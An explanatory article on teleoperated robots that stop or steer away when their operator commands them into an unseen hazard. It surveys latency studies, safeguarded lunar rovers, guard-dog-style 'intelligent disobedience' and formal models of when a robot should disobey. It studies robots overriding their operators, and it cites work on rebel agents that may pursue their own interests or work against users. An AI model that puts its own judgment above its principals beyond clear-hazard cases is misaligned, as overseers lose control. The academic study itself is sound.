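# Teleoperated robots that override an operator who is unaware of a hazard: safety, authority and mission success

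## Remote operation and the hazards an operator cannot see

Teleoperation is the control of a robot or vehicle by a person at a distance, through a communication link. Organisations use it where sending a person would be dangerous, slow or impossible, such as in collapsed buildings, in contaminated plants and on the Moon. More recently, they have used it to drive cars on city streets from an office. The operator, who commands the robot, relies on camera pictures, maps and instrument readings, and so knows the robot's surroundings only in part. The robot's own sensors sometimes detect a hazard (anything that would cause harm or end the mission if the robot carried out its current command) that the operator has not noticed. The robot's software can then carry out the command anyway, warn the operator, stop the robot or steer it away. Stopping and steering away are overrides, in which the robot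 changes or rejects an operator's command to avoid a hazard.

An operator in a van outside a damaged building might steer a small tracked robot through it to search for survivors. The operator's screen shows the picture from a forward camera and a floor plan marked with the robot's position. The plan shows every wall, but it was drawn before the damage, so it leaves out the ceiling panels, pipes and broken furniture that now lie in the corridors. The operator drives the robot forward along a corridor that is empty on the plan. A laser rangefinder on the robot's front detects a fallen beam half a metre ahead, just below the camera's view.

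### The teleoperation loop and its delays

Every teleoperated robot works in a loop. Sensors capture the scene, the robot's computer compresses and sends the data, and a screen displays them to the operator, who decides what to do and moves a control. The command travels back and the motors carry it out, which changes the scene in front of the camera. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) traces this description to work by Sheridan and Ferrell in 1963. Every stage adds delay, including easily forgotten ones such as signal filtering and the movement of mechanical parts. The paper therefore advises engineers to measure the time from the command to the actual motion, rather than rely on the speed of the control algorithm.

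Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its appearance to the operator, or between a command and its execution. Engineers measure these two delays separately. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) defines glass-to-glass latency as the time a video frame takes to get from the camera sensor to the display screen. Motion-to-motion latency is the time between the operator moving a control and the vehicle making the matching movement.

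In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured both halves of the delay on a remotely driven car in Luxembourg. They attached gyroscopes to the operator's steering wheel and the car's, put a small light in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's monitor, and synchronised the clocks by GPS. Over a commercial 5G network, the two halves averaged 193 and 306 milliseconds, about half a second in total.

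| Step in the loop | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms |
| Video processing in the car | 39 ms |
| Network, car to operator | 15 ms |
| Video processing at the operator's station | 10 ms |
| Monitor | 8 ms |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Command processing at both ends | 20 ms |
| Network, operator to car | 10 ms |
| Steering controller and mechanism | 270 ms |

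The radio network, which is usually blamed for delay, accounted for about 25 of the 500 milliseconds, and moving from 4G to 5G saved only 10 to 20. The camera and the steering mechanism together took nearly 400. Provost and colleagues inferred the camera and steering figures by subtracting the other steps from the totals. They tested a stationary car in a car park close to the operator's station, so the delay could be longer for a moving car in poor coverage. The total also excludes the operator's reaction time.

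Delays in other systems can be much shorter or longer than that half second. For a humanoid robot controlled remotely over Wi-Fi, *Teleopit* (2026) reports 0.05 to 0.15 seconds from an initiating motion to the first visible response. For a vehicle on the Moon, the radio signal's round trip alone takes 2.6 seconds. How much delay an operator can tolerate is less certain. Provost and colleagues cite a finding that performance starts to fall at 0.1 seconds and becomes unacceptable beyond 0.5, but it comes from a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games. They also cite a recommended maximum of 0.17 seconds from a review of interfaces for teleoperated robots.

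### Why operators miss hazards

A forward camera misses hazards beside, behind and directly under the robot. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field study of remotely driven full-size vehicles, adds that remote operators cannot feel the forces on the vehicle or hear its surroundings. The operator in the van therefore does not feel the robot's track ride up on the beam, as a driver on board would. Designers can restore some of the missing information. In *NimbRo Rescue*, Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018) describe a disaster-response robot with a camera under its body that lets operators watch the wheels and the ground beneath them. Each extra view, though, takes up bandwidth and screen space.

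Even a hazard in full view may look smaller or further away than it is, because a flat picture gives weak depth cues. *Lunokhod-1 Soviet Lunar Surface Vehicle* (Kassel, 1971) reports that when crews trained to drive the Soviet rover, which reached the Moon in November 1970, dangerous situations arose mainly from errors in estimating the size and distance of obstacles. The drivers viewed the lunar surface through an on-screen grid, in which two converging lines marked where the wheels would run and cross-lines gave a scale.

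Modern remote drivers, with far better cameras, still report trouble of this kind. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, surveyed 19 people who drive cars remotely in Las Vegas for the company Vay, where Hans works. Some 58 per cent named braking as a challenge, with difficulties in judging distance and speed and in driving without the feel of the car. The study also covers 14,292 km of remote driving by 25 trainees, with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers took over 183 times, or about once every 78 km, because the trainee had reacted late, wrongly or not at all. The rate dropped sharply over a trainee's first 400 km, and only two of the 183 cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car. The count covers every kind of human error. A trainee who brakes late for a stop sign may have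 misjudged the distance or may have been impatient, so the safety drivers caught at most 183 hazards that trainees had not noticed.

Video also reaches the operator late. With half a second of delay, a search robot moving at half a metre per second is 25 cm ahead of where its operator sees it. The problem was much worse on Lunokhod-1, whose driver received one picture every 3 to 20 seconds and steered partly from memory of rocks that had left the frame. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) lists lost data packets and limited bandwidth as problems alongside delay. A frozen picture of an empty corridor looks just like a live one. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest run by the US defence research agency, the organisers deliberately degraded the link during the indoor tasks. Schwarz and colleagues coped by combining a fast, low-capacity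 channel with a slow, high-capacity one, which gave their operators both current information and detailed pictures.

The floor plan in the van is out of date because someone drew it before the ceiling came down. A new map can also miss hazards. *ASAP-MO* (Vannini, Dubois and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated nuclear inspection in which bright lamps stood in for radiation sources. A robot marked each source on a map by projecting its camera readings onto points measured by its lidar, a scanner that maps surfaces with laser light. When the robot came close to a lamp on the ground, the camera detected the lamp, but the lidar scanned parallel to the ground and did not cover the same spot. The software had no point to attach the reading to, so the source never appeared on the map. An operator who steered by the map alone would have thought the area was safe.

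Last, a hazard can be on the screen while the operator is looking at something else. Lunokhod-1's driver divided attention between the television picture and the needles for roll, pitch and course, and on difficult ground an engineer called out the roll and pitch readings over a loudspeaker. Lunokhod-1 had a crew of five on Earth, but many current plans give one operator several robots. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* that supervising more robots increases mental load until performance suffers. In their 16 search missions, teams with an operator responded more slowly to information from the robots than teams without one. Adding information to the screen does not always help, because a poor interface can hide a reading the operator needs.

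### Situation awareness

All these causes impair what human factors researchers call situation awareness, which they commonly divide into three levels. At the first, the operator perceives the elements of the robot's surroundings, such as a grey strip along the bottom of the picture. At the second, the operator understands what they mean, in this case that the strip is a beam too high for the tracks to climb. At the third, the operator anticipates that the robot will hit the beam in about a second and may jam against it.

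A failure at any level leads the operator to give the same command, to move forward, but the right remedy depends on the failure. An alarm that marks the beam on the screen helps an operator who never saw it, but does little for one who saw it and judged it low enough to cross.

Poor visibility hurts some tasks more than others. In *Evaluating the Effects of Limited Perception on Interactive Decisions*, Valtazanos and Ramamoorthy had 40 people control a small humanoid robot, first with a full view of the arena and then mainly through the robot's own camera. Losing the full view made little difference in a task where the person had to work out which of two targets an autonomous robot was heading for and walk to the other. In the other task, the person's robot kept goal against an autonomous penalty taker, which required constantly estimating where both robots and the ball were. About two thirds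 of the participants saved fewer goals with the restricted view, and only 4 of 30 saved more. Under the restriction, most people did worse than an autonomous goalkeeper with the same limited view. Saving penalties is very different from working in rubble, and experiments that deliberately hide obstacles from operators test the effect of unseen hazards more directly. Still, the result suggests that an operator who manages well in a clear corridor may struggle as soon as the scene starts to move or positions have to be exact.

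### What the operator knows and the robot does not

The operator may also know things that the robot does not. Suppose the search robot gets past the beam and reaches a doorway covered by a heavy curtain. The rangefinder measures a surface half a metre ahead, much as it did in the corridor. The operator sees the cloth stirring in the draught, knows the robot is heavy enough to push through, and has just heard from a rescue worker that someone was calling from the room beyond. If the robot responds to almost identical sensor data by stopping, as it did when it saved the mission at the beam, a survivor could die.

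Robinson and colleagues similarly describe the operator as contributing foresight, awareness of context and a sense of which tasks are most urgent. In their missions, operators stepped in to send robots towards areas likely to yield finds and to guide them through places where the robots tended to make errors. But an operator's grasp of context depends on what they can see, and an operator whose picture has frozen cannot tell a curtain from a wall either. Neither the sensors nor the operator is the better judge in every case, so a rule that always favours one of them will sometimes pick the wrong one.

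### From Lunokhod to safeguarded teleoperation

Robots that guard against their own operators' commands existed before there was a term for them. Kassel's RAND Corporation report, compiled from Soviet publications, describes a "safety override system" on Lunokhod-1 that stopped the rover when its roll, pitch or wheel-motor load reached a set limit. *50 years of Lunokhod-1 and Lunar Roving Vehicle (LRV-1)* (Malenkov, Scott and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that includes engineers and drivers of the rovers, confirms that the automation unit gave the stop command by itself in emergencies.

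This protection was limited because the sensors measured the rover's own tilt and strain, not the ground ahead, so they could respond to a crater wall only once the rover was on it. Kassel thought this was enough at the rover's usual speed of roughly 1 km/h, even though the crew's response came about 5 seconds after an event on the Moon. However, Kassel expected the need for onboard control to rise steeply with speed. A failure on the next rover, Lunokhod-2, gave another reason for an onboard stop. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Day a Soviet Moon Rover Refused to Stop*, its operators spotted a crater ahead in February 1973, sent a stop command and watched the pictures keep shifting. The rover halted only after they had repeated the command three times. The team traced the fault to a signal scrambler in the radio system, which an onboard stop does not depend on.

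The idea took its modern form in the 1990s with the use of forward-looking sensors, in work on prototype lunar rovers at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Safeguarded Teleoperation for Lunar Rovers*, Krotkov, Simmons and colleagues (1996) described an approach in which a person drives in benign conditions and onboard software overwrites the person's commands in hazardous ones. They tested untrained operators with and without the safeguard, doubled the accuracy of the rover's dead reckoning (its running estimate of position from its own motion), and made the controller 18 times faster. The safeguard was effective in a 10 km field trial even with malicious drivers, who are a harder test than inattentive ones.

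A year later the group added a laser scanner to complement the rover's stereo cameras. It scanned the strip of ground one metre ahead four times a second. *Field Trials of a Prototype Lunar Rover under Multi-Sensor Safeguarded Teleoperation Control* (Krotkov, Hebert and colleagues, 1997) reports that the laser missed no hazards and raised few false alarms. The complete system still averaged 0.8 failures per kilometre over 43 km of Moon-like terrain, or about 34 in total.

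Later work made the division between driving and guarding less strict. *A Safeguarded Teleoperation Controller* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2001) presents a controller for unknown terrain that combines safeguarding with map building and supports arrangements ranging from direct driving to supervision of a robot that largely drives itself. *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2001) describes collaborative control, which treats operator and robot as partners who exchange information through dialogue. Under this scheme, a robot that meets the curtain can stop, send the operator the camera image and request a decision, and the operator can reply that driving through is acceptable.

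## What counts as an override

A robot overrides its operator when it receives a command it could carry out, but its software responds to a detected hazard by making it move differently from what the operator commanded. This excludes differences caused by the ordinary imprecision of machinery, such as the lag in a car's steering.

The hazard does not have to be real. A search robot that stops at a curtain because its rangefinder registers a solid surface has overridden its operator as much as one that stops at a fallen beam. The stop at the curtain is an unneeded override, meaning a response to a hazard that was not there or did not matter. The hazard also does not have to be an obstacle. Darvish and colleagues suggest that similar software could keep a humanoid robot from falling over or from moving into a singular configuration, a pose in which its joints can no longer move a hand or foot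 in every direction.

### From warning to takeover

The table lists the main ways the robot can respond, starting with the one that takes the least control from the operator. In each case, the operator of the search robot is pushing the control stick forward and the beam is half a metre ahead.

| Form | What the robot does | What the operator loses | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sounds an alarm or marks the beam on the screen, and drives on | Nothing | No |
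| Resistance in the stick | Pushes back against the operator's hand, but obeys a firm push | Some ease of control | No |
| Speed limit | Creeps forward more slowly than commanded | Choice of speed | Yes |
| Stop | Halts short of the beam | Movement in that direction | Yes |
| Steering away | Turns towards a gap beside the beam | Choice of direction | Yes |
| Full takeover | Ignores the stick and backs out of the corridor | All control, for a time | Yes |

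A warning or a resisting stick only informs the operator, whose command still determines how the robot moves. An operator who misses the alarm will hit the beam. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) describes a system for two-armed robots that estimates whether a motion is feasible and uses the estimate to regulate its interaction with the operator. By design, it does not directly alter or override the operator's commands. Resistance becomes an override, however, if it is strong enough to lock the stick, because the operator then cannot give the forward command and the effect is the same as a stop.

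Real systems often combine several forms. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot behaviour called guarded motion, used at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The robot measures the distance to nearby obstacles by laser and sonar, and calculates the highest speed from which it could still stop about two inches (5 cm) short of them. As the distance shrinks, the software lowers the speed in many small steps, so the robot halts at the same distance whatever speed the operator commands. If the robot is only passing an obstacle, guarded motion may slow the robot but does not stop it.

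The operator's screen shows red ovals beside a picture of the robot's wheels to mark blocked directions, so the operator can see why the robot has overridden a command. Because operators can overlook the ovals, Bruemmer and colleagues added a joystick that resists movement in a blocked direction and vibrates if the operator keeps pushing. The resistance signals an override that is already in force.

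### Overrides on the scales of automation

Engineers often rate a machine's autonomy on a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, applies a later version of the scale to robots. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the robot suggests an alternative, which the person can reject. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto its decision before carrying it out. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting for a veto. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its software selects the event for reporting at level 9. At level 10 it decides and acts alone.

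A robot that guards against its operator's mistakes moves between levels on this scale during a drive. While the corridor is clear, it works at level 1. If it suggests on the screen going left around the beam, it is at level 4. Stopping with a message is level 7, and stopping without one is level 8 or 9. The robot returns to level 1 as soon as the operator backs away from the beam.

The agricultural review also divides a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An alarm and a stop can use the same laser and the same detection software, so the first two stages may be identical. A stop also automates the choice and the action, which an alarm leaves to the operator.

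Beer and colleagues have proposed another ten levels for robots, running from manual control to full automation. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, says they mainly concern how the person and the robot divide sensing, planning and acting. When the search robot warns the operator, it contributes only to the sensing. When it stops, it also takes over the acting, but the operator still has to plan what to do next. When it steers towards the gap, it also takes over some of the planning, so its software needs a safe alternative as well as a reason to reject the command.

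Operators of the Idaho robots did not work with a ten-level scale. They chose from four modes:

- In tele mode, the operator controls every movement and the robot does not intervene.
- In safe mode, the operator still drives, but guarded motion prevents collisions.
- In shared mode, the robot finds its own path and the operator can step in. It can also put scripted questions on the screen, such as "Path blocked! Continue left or right?"
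- In autonomous mode, the operator assigns a task, such as patrolling or searching a region, and the robot handles all the driving.

Overrides occur mainly in safe mode. Override authority is the permission to override, together with the limits on what the robot may do. The robot has none in tele mode, which can be useful. Bruemmer and colleagues recommend tele mode for pushing open a door or shifting a chair, and an operator could also use it to push through the curtain. In shared mode the robot is already driving, so a disagreement usually begins when the operator interrupts it. In autonomous mode the operator gives no steering commands for the robot to refuse.

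### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs provided a model for overrides that depend on more than the distance to an obstacle. "Hop up" is the usual command for getting a stalled guide dog to move on. A handler who cannot see an approaching car may give it at the kerb, and the dog has learned to ignore it. This trained refusal is known as intelligent disobedience. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) uses it as a guide to what robot assistants should be able to do. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the situation as a game between a leader and a follower, and defines intelligent disobedience as an assistant's deliberate override of an instruction to prevent harm.

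The comparison with teleoperation is close, since in both cases the one giving the command knows the destination and the one carrying it out has a better view of the danger. But a guide has to hold back a person, and Mirsky and Stone expect a robot guide to need a carefully controlled amount of force to do so. A teleoperated robot only has to refrain from carrying out the command. The beam also endangers the robot, the mission and anyone lying in the rubble, but not the operator in the van.

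Mirsky and Stone break intelligent disobedience into five steps. At the beam, they would work as follows:

1. The software holds standing goals, which Mirsky and Stone call global objectives. The search robot must not injure anyone, break down or get stuck. To apply these goals, the software needs to know the robot's abilities, such as how high a step its tracks can climb.
2. It identifies the operator's immediate goal, or local objective, which is to reach the room at the end of the corridor.
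3. It works out how the operator means to get there, a step called plan recognition. The operator is holding the stick fully forward in a corridor that the floor plan shows as empty, which suggests a plan to drive straight through and no knowledge of the beam.
4. It runs a consistency check on that plan. The robot would hit the beam in about a second, in conflict with its standing goals. A jammed robot would not reach the room either.
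5. It settles the conflict through mediation. The options range from finding another way to the same destination to ignoring the operator's goal altogether. The robot could stop and wait, for example, or turn towards the gap.

At the curtain, the rangefinder gives almost the same reading, so the robot needs plan recognition to tell the two cases apart. An operator who has slowed down, lined the robot up with the doorway and pointed the camera at the moving cloth probably intends to push through. The consistency check then depends on whether the cloth will give way, and the robot can ask the operator about that. Mirsky and Stone recommend that the robot ask or explain first when a plan seems unlikely to achieve the immediate goal, and look for a different solution when the plan conflicts with a strict standing goal.

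Plan recognition is also hard to do in the second before a collision. In 2021, Mirsky and Stone judged that the best software was fast enough for closed environments with predefined settings but could not yet work in open ones. A damaged building is an open environment because it contains debris that no designer listed in advance.

By their standard, many overrides are not intelligent disobedience. Their example is a smart wheelchair that keeps its user from hitting a wall, which it can do without reasoning about where the user wants to go. Guarded motion is excluded for the same reason, as is Lunokhod-1's automatic stop when the rover tilted too far. Mirsky's 2025 paper uses the term more loosely. Its examples include a teleoperated robot that detects an obstacle or other danger the operator is unaware of, and the robot does not have to infer the operator's plan. The stricter usage is more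 informative because it picks out the robots that have some chance of telling a real obstacle, such as a beam, from a harmless one, such as a curtain.

The 2025 paper also grades disobedience on a scale of autonomy from L0 (none) to L5 (full). At L2, a robot ignores a command, as a guide dog does when it refuses to step into the road. At L3, it takes control for a limited time, as the dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. Stopping at the beam is therefore L2, and steering through the gap is L3. Some of Mirsky's examples blur this boundary. A wheelchair that blends its user's steering with its own goals appears at L2, although blending can change the direction of travel. A surgical robot that pauses a human surgeon's stitching when it detects bleeding appears at L3, although a pause is a kind of stop. Disobedience can also mean breaking a designer's constraint (L4) or rejecting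 the mission (L5), neither of which has to involve an operator's command.

In *Intelligent Disobedience* (2023), a four-page paper, Somasundaram, Kiselev and Loutfi draw on guide-dog training methods to propose a framework for managing what they call human-induced interaction failures in teleoperation. These failures begin when an operator gives a faulty, dangerous or misleading instruction. *Intelligent Disobedience* describes them as often overlooked, because people assume that designers always build robots to obey, however automated the robots are. It adds that teleoperation leaves little tolerance for the after-effects of failure, since the robots work in unstructured places. Örebro University's page on Kavyaa Somasundaram lists two related workshop papers from the same year, one on users' experience of such failures.

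Treating overrides as a way of handling failure is useful because it draws attention to bad commands as well as broken robots. The term "human-induced" fits the beam example less well, because the operator's command was sensible given what the screen showed.

### Refusals and failures that are not overrides

From the van, a robot that has stopped for a beam can look like one with a dead motor, but only the stop for the beam is an override. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn that talk of disobedient robots risks confusing true disobedience with a mere failure to conform. Mirsky gives the example of a factory arm that stops its routine because of a faulty motor. Lunokhod-2 malfunctioned in the opposite way when it kept driving after a stop command. The operator should look for a hazard after an override and for a fault after a malfunction. A dirty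 sensor can cause both at once by making the robot override a command to avoid a hazard that exists only in its data.

A robot can also refuse a command for moral or social reasons. Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, describes work by Briggs and Scheutz at Tufts University on a robot that checks five conditions before it accepts an order:

- whether it knows how to do the task
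- whether it is physically able to
- whether it can do the task now
- whether the person has the authority to give the order
- whether the task would violate a norm

In one demonstration, the robot refuses to walk forward because it would fall off a table, which is an override. In another, it refuses because the person giving the order does not have the right relationship to it, which has nothing to do with a hazard. Briggs and Scheutz treat danger as one kind of norm violation, so their fifth condition covers both overrides and moral refusals. If the search robot's operator commands it to film an injured person against the rescue service's privacy rules, a refusal would be moral rather than an override, because the filming endangers nobody and does not end the mission. Refusing a command to drive over the same person would be an override, because the command is dangerous as well as wrong.

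Correcting a mistake that poses no hazard does not count as an override either. In *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022), a study of handheld robots, a person and a robot lay coloured tiles in a pattern. When the pattern needs no more black tiles, the robot refuses to pick one up and points to the red stack.

All these refusals fit into a wider class. Coman and Aha (2018), in *AI Rebel Agents*, define rebel agents as intelligent agents that can oppose the goals or plans assigned to them, or the attitudes or behaviour of other agents. The purposes of such rebellion include safety, ethics, correct execution of a task and support for diverse points of view. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, note that the wider class includes agents that disobey because they misunderstand a command,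 pursue their own interests or work against the user. Intelligent disobedience covers only cases where the designers intended the robot to be able to disobey and the robot does so for the person's benefit. The wider framework has one advantage for teleoperation, which is that it includes a stage after the rebellion. The five steps end with the robot's decision and do not cover what the operator and robot do next.

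Finally, people often use "override" for the reverse case, in which a person interrupts a robot that is driving itself. An operator does this by giving a joystick command in Idaho's shared mode, and a supervisor does it by redirecting an autonomous warehouse robot. Whether the robot should refuse is then a question only if the person's correction leads towards a hazard.

### Hard cases

If the search robot slows from 0.5 to 0.2 metres per second near some loose bricks without displaying a message, this is still an override, because the definition depends on the motion and its cause, not on whether the operator knows. The missing message is a design fault, though, because the operator may blame a weak battery or a slow link, push harder on the stick and never look for the bricks. A permanent top speed of 0.5 metres per second is not an override, because it is a property of the machine, like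 the size of its motors, and not a response to a hazard.

A robot that obeys but takes a different path is harder to classify, because whether it has overridden the operator depends on the command. If the operator selects the doorway on a map and the robot drives around the beam to reach it, the robot has done what it was told. If the operator pushes the stick forward and the robot follows the same curve, it has overridden a command about direction. A line drawn on the map falls between these cases. The operator would accept the detour if the line was meant as a rough route, but not if it was meant to avoid a weak patch of floor. Designers can remove much of the doubt by having the operator mark which parts of a route are fixed.

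The last case is a robot that asks permission and waits for an answer. In shared mode, the Idaho robots originally started freeing themselves automatically when stuck. Some users reported confusion, and video recordings showed that this behaviour could lead to a fight for control between operator and robot. Bruemmer and colleagues changed it so that the robot asks permission first. A manoeuvre the operator has approved is not an override, since it follows the operator's latest instruction. But if the robot halts at the beam while the operator is still commanding it forward, the halt is an override even though the robot also asks a question. If it drives on slowly enough to get an answer in time, it has overridden only the speed.

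A time limit on the operator's reply also affects what counts as an override. A robot that backs away unless the operator objects within one second treats silence as consent, but the operator may be silent only because the picture has frozen. If the link has a total delay of half a second, the operator has half a second to read the question and respond. If the robot were on the Moon and the operator on Earth, the robot would back away before any objection could reach it.

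## Whether the robot should override

The case for stopping the search robot at the fallen beam rests on five premises:

1. The operator's command leads into a hazard.
2. The operator does not know about the hazard.
3. An operator who knew about it would withdraw the command.
4. There is no time to tell the operator.
5. Overriding the command leads to a better result than obeying it.

If all five premises are true, the robot does what the operator would have asked for, and overriding is hard to object to. But the robot can rarely be sure of any of them. In the curtain example, the first premise is false, so the argument fails.

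### Contact that is part of the task

A robot can detect a solid object correctly and still misjudge the hazard, because some tasks, such as pushing open a door, require contact. Mirsky gives examples from hospitals, where a nurse may approach a delivery robot to take medicine from it and a patient may approach it for a selfie. A robot that backed away from both would be useless. In a more extreme case, the operator of a bomb-disposal robot drives it towards the most dangerous object on the site, because its owners would rather lose the robot than a technician. Software that treated closeness to explosives as a hazard would block the whole mission.

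These cases show that designers cannot define a hazard by distance or contact alone. Pushing a door is a hazard only if it would break something that matters or leave the robot unable to continue. If the operator declares the contact in advance, the robot can limit its force instead of refusing to touch the door. That permission must cover only the door, not a person standing behind it. Likewise, the bomb-disposal robot should accept an order to approach the bomb, but it has good reason to refuse one that would tip it into a ditch on the way.

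### What the operator knows

An operator who drives straight at an obstacle may not have noticed it, may have judged it harmless, or may have decided that the damage is worth it. The robot receives the same forward command in each case. It cannot directly observe what the operator knows, but it can gather evidence from what the screen showed, where the operator looked, and how the operator drove and responded to warnings.

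The easiest way for the robot to judge whether the operator is unaware of an obstacle is to check whether it has appeared on the operator's screen. The software can work this out from the obstacle's position and the direction of each camera. *TriPilot-FF* (2026) describes a two-armed mobile robot that can carry a box. The box blocks the head camera's view of nearby obstacles, and the wrist cameras mainly show the grip and the surface of the box. If the lidar detects an obstacle that no camera has shown, the operator is almost certainly unaware of it. If a camera has shown the obstacle, the operator still may not have noticed it.

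Eye tracking can help show whether an operator has noticed a hazard. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey, describes the usual procedure in cars. One camera tracks the driver's gaze, another records the road, and software matches the two to find objects the driver has not looked at. But according to the survey, a driver may look at an object without taking it in.

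In *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), 20 people drove in a virtual-reality simulator and pressed a button whenever they noticed a vehicle or pedestrian. A simple rule counted an object as noticed if the driver had looked at it in the previous ten seconds. It agreed with the button presses for only 47 per cent of objects, worse than the 53 per cent achieved by labelling every object as unnoticed. People notice things at the edge of their vision, and they also look at things without registering them. A neural network that combined the driver's gaze history with the layout of the scene reached 72 per cent on drivers who were not in its training data.

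Gaze may be even harder to interpret in teleoperation. In *Attune* (2026), participants watched robots through an interface with six video views. Their attention was sustained when they could tell what a robot was trying to do, but their gaze became passive when they couldn't. A robot that has just stopped for no visible reason is likely to leave its operator unsure of its intent, so gaze may be least informative right after an override. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) also notes that people who look at something do not necessarily intend to act on it. A long look at the curtain therefore suggests that the operator has seen it, but not that they mean to drive through.

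The way a person moves is also evidence of whether they have noticed a hazard. Koide and Miura (2020), in *Collision Risk Assessment via Awareness Estimation Toward Robotic Attendant*, designed software for a robot that accompanies people with dementia and steps in only when they seem unaware of an obstacle. They assumed that a person who is unaware of an object acts as if it did not exist. This let them create training data without hurting anyone, by adding virtual obstacles to recorded paths of real pedestrians. In their test, four students wore glasses that hid a light cardboard box on the floor, and they bumped into it on 10 of 15 walks. From 10 metres away, the software predicted all 10 collisions, but it also predicted collisions in 2 of the 5 walks that ended safely.

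An operator who brakes or swerves near the beam has probably seen it. Steady driving is harder to interpret, because an operator who has decided to push through the curtain drives the same way as one who hasn't noticed it. Koide and Miura's assumption only separates operators who avoid an obstacle from those who don't, so it can't distinguish these two cases. Latency adds to the problem, because a braking command may still be in transit when the robot has to act.

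An acknowledged warning can distinguish an operator who is unaware of a hazard from one who is proceeding deliberately. If the robot marks a beam on the screen and the operator presses a button to confirm the warning but keeps driving, that is evidence that the operator knows about the beam and intends to continue. The evidence is weaker if frequent false alarms have taught the operator to press the button by habit.

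Results from cars suggest that even imperfect estimates of awareness are useful. In *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2024) modelled risk using both what the driver had overlooked and the driver's style, such as defensive or confident. In simulations, their model warned earlier and made fewer warning errors than one without information about the driver. *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* used 93 real encounters between a vehicle and a pedestrian, and found that models estimated collision risk better when they accounted for the driver's attention.

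*Considering Human Factors in Risk Maps for Robust and Foresighted Driver Warning* (2023) proposes software that compares a risk map of the scene as the driver wrongly perceives it with a risk map of the real scene. The same method would suit the search robot, with the operator's map built from the old floor plan and whatever the camera has shown. If driving forward is sensible on that map but disastrous on the robot's own, the operator is probably unaware of the beam.

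### What the operator would want

An operator who sees a beam in the robot's path might still choose to ram it, accepting a broken track, to reach a survivor calling from the room beyond. An operator who has not seen the beam might make the same choice if they knew about it, so a lack of awareness does not prove that the operator would want the robot to stop them.

Software can also infer the wrong goal from an operator's commands. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) gives an example in which a robot arm assists its user by inferring what the user is reaching for. The user wants to open a drawer, but the software's list of possible goals contains only a notepad and a roll of tape. As the user steers towards the drawer, the software assigns a higher and higher probability to the notepad next to it. The user and robot become deadlocked, with the user pushing towards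 the drawer and the robot resisting without returning control.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this problem mathematically. In their model, a person gives orders to a robot that shares the person's interests but does not know exactly what they are. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which for the search robot might be damage, time and battery use. Only the person knows the weights. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes slips, and chooses each possible order with a probability proportional to

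exp(*Q*/β),

where *Q* is the value of the order and β sets how erratic the person is. With β near zero the person almost always gives the best order, and with a very large β the orders are random. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and then takes the action that is best according to its estimate, whether or not that is what the person ordered.

Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that always obeys. A robot's obedience is the probability that it carries out an order, and its autonomy advantage is the average extra value it gains over carrying out the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so another robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. They prove that a robot that has a correct model and acts on the average of its beliefs about the weights never does worse on average than an obedient one. The best robot obeys every order only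 if the person never makes a mistake. As it learns, it comes to follow only optimal orders.

This apparently strong argument for overriding depends on the robot having the right list of features. In simulations with ten features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robot. For example, if the search robot's list includes damage, time and battery use but not survivors, ramming the beam scores badly on every listed feature. No sensible set of weights would then make ramming the best action, so the robot would refuse however many times the operator repeated the order.

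Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and records how often the weights it estimates from a single order would have led it to carry out that order. If it estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, a common method, this should happen nearly always. If agreement is low, the robot probably lacks a feature that matters to the person, and should obey. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

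However, their model does not fit an unaware operator well, because it treats mistakes as random slips by a person who can see the situation. An operator who cannot see the beam gives the same wrong order every time, and software that learned from those orders would infer that the operator prefers to hit beams. The proofs also use a simplified version of the model in which each step is independent of the next, so no action can destroy the robot and end the mission. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust a robot's estimate of what the operator values, but a weaker reason to distrust a laser measurement.

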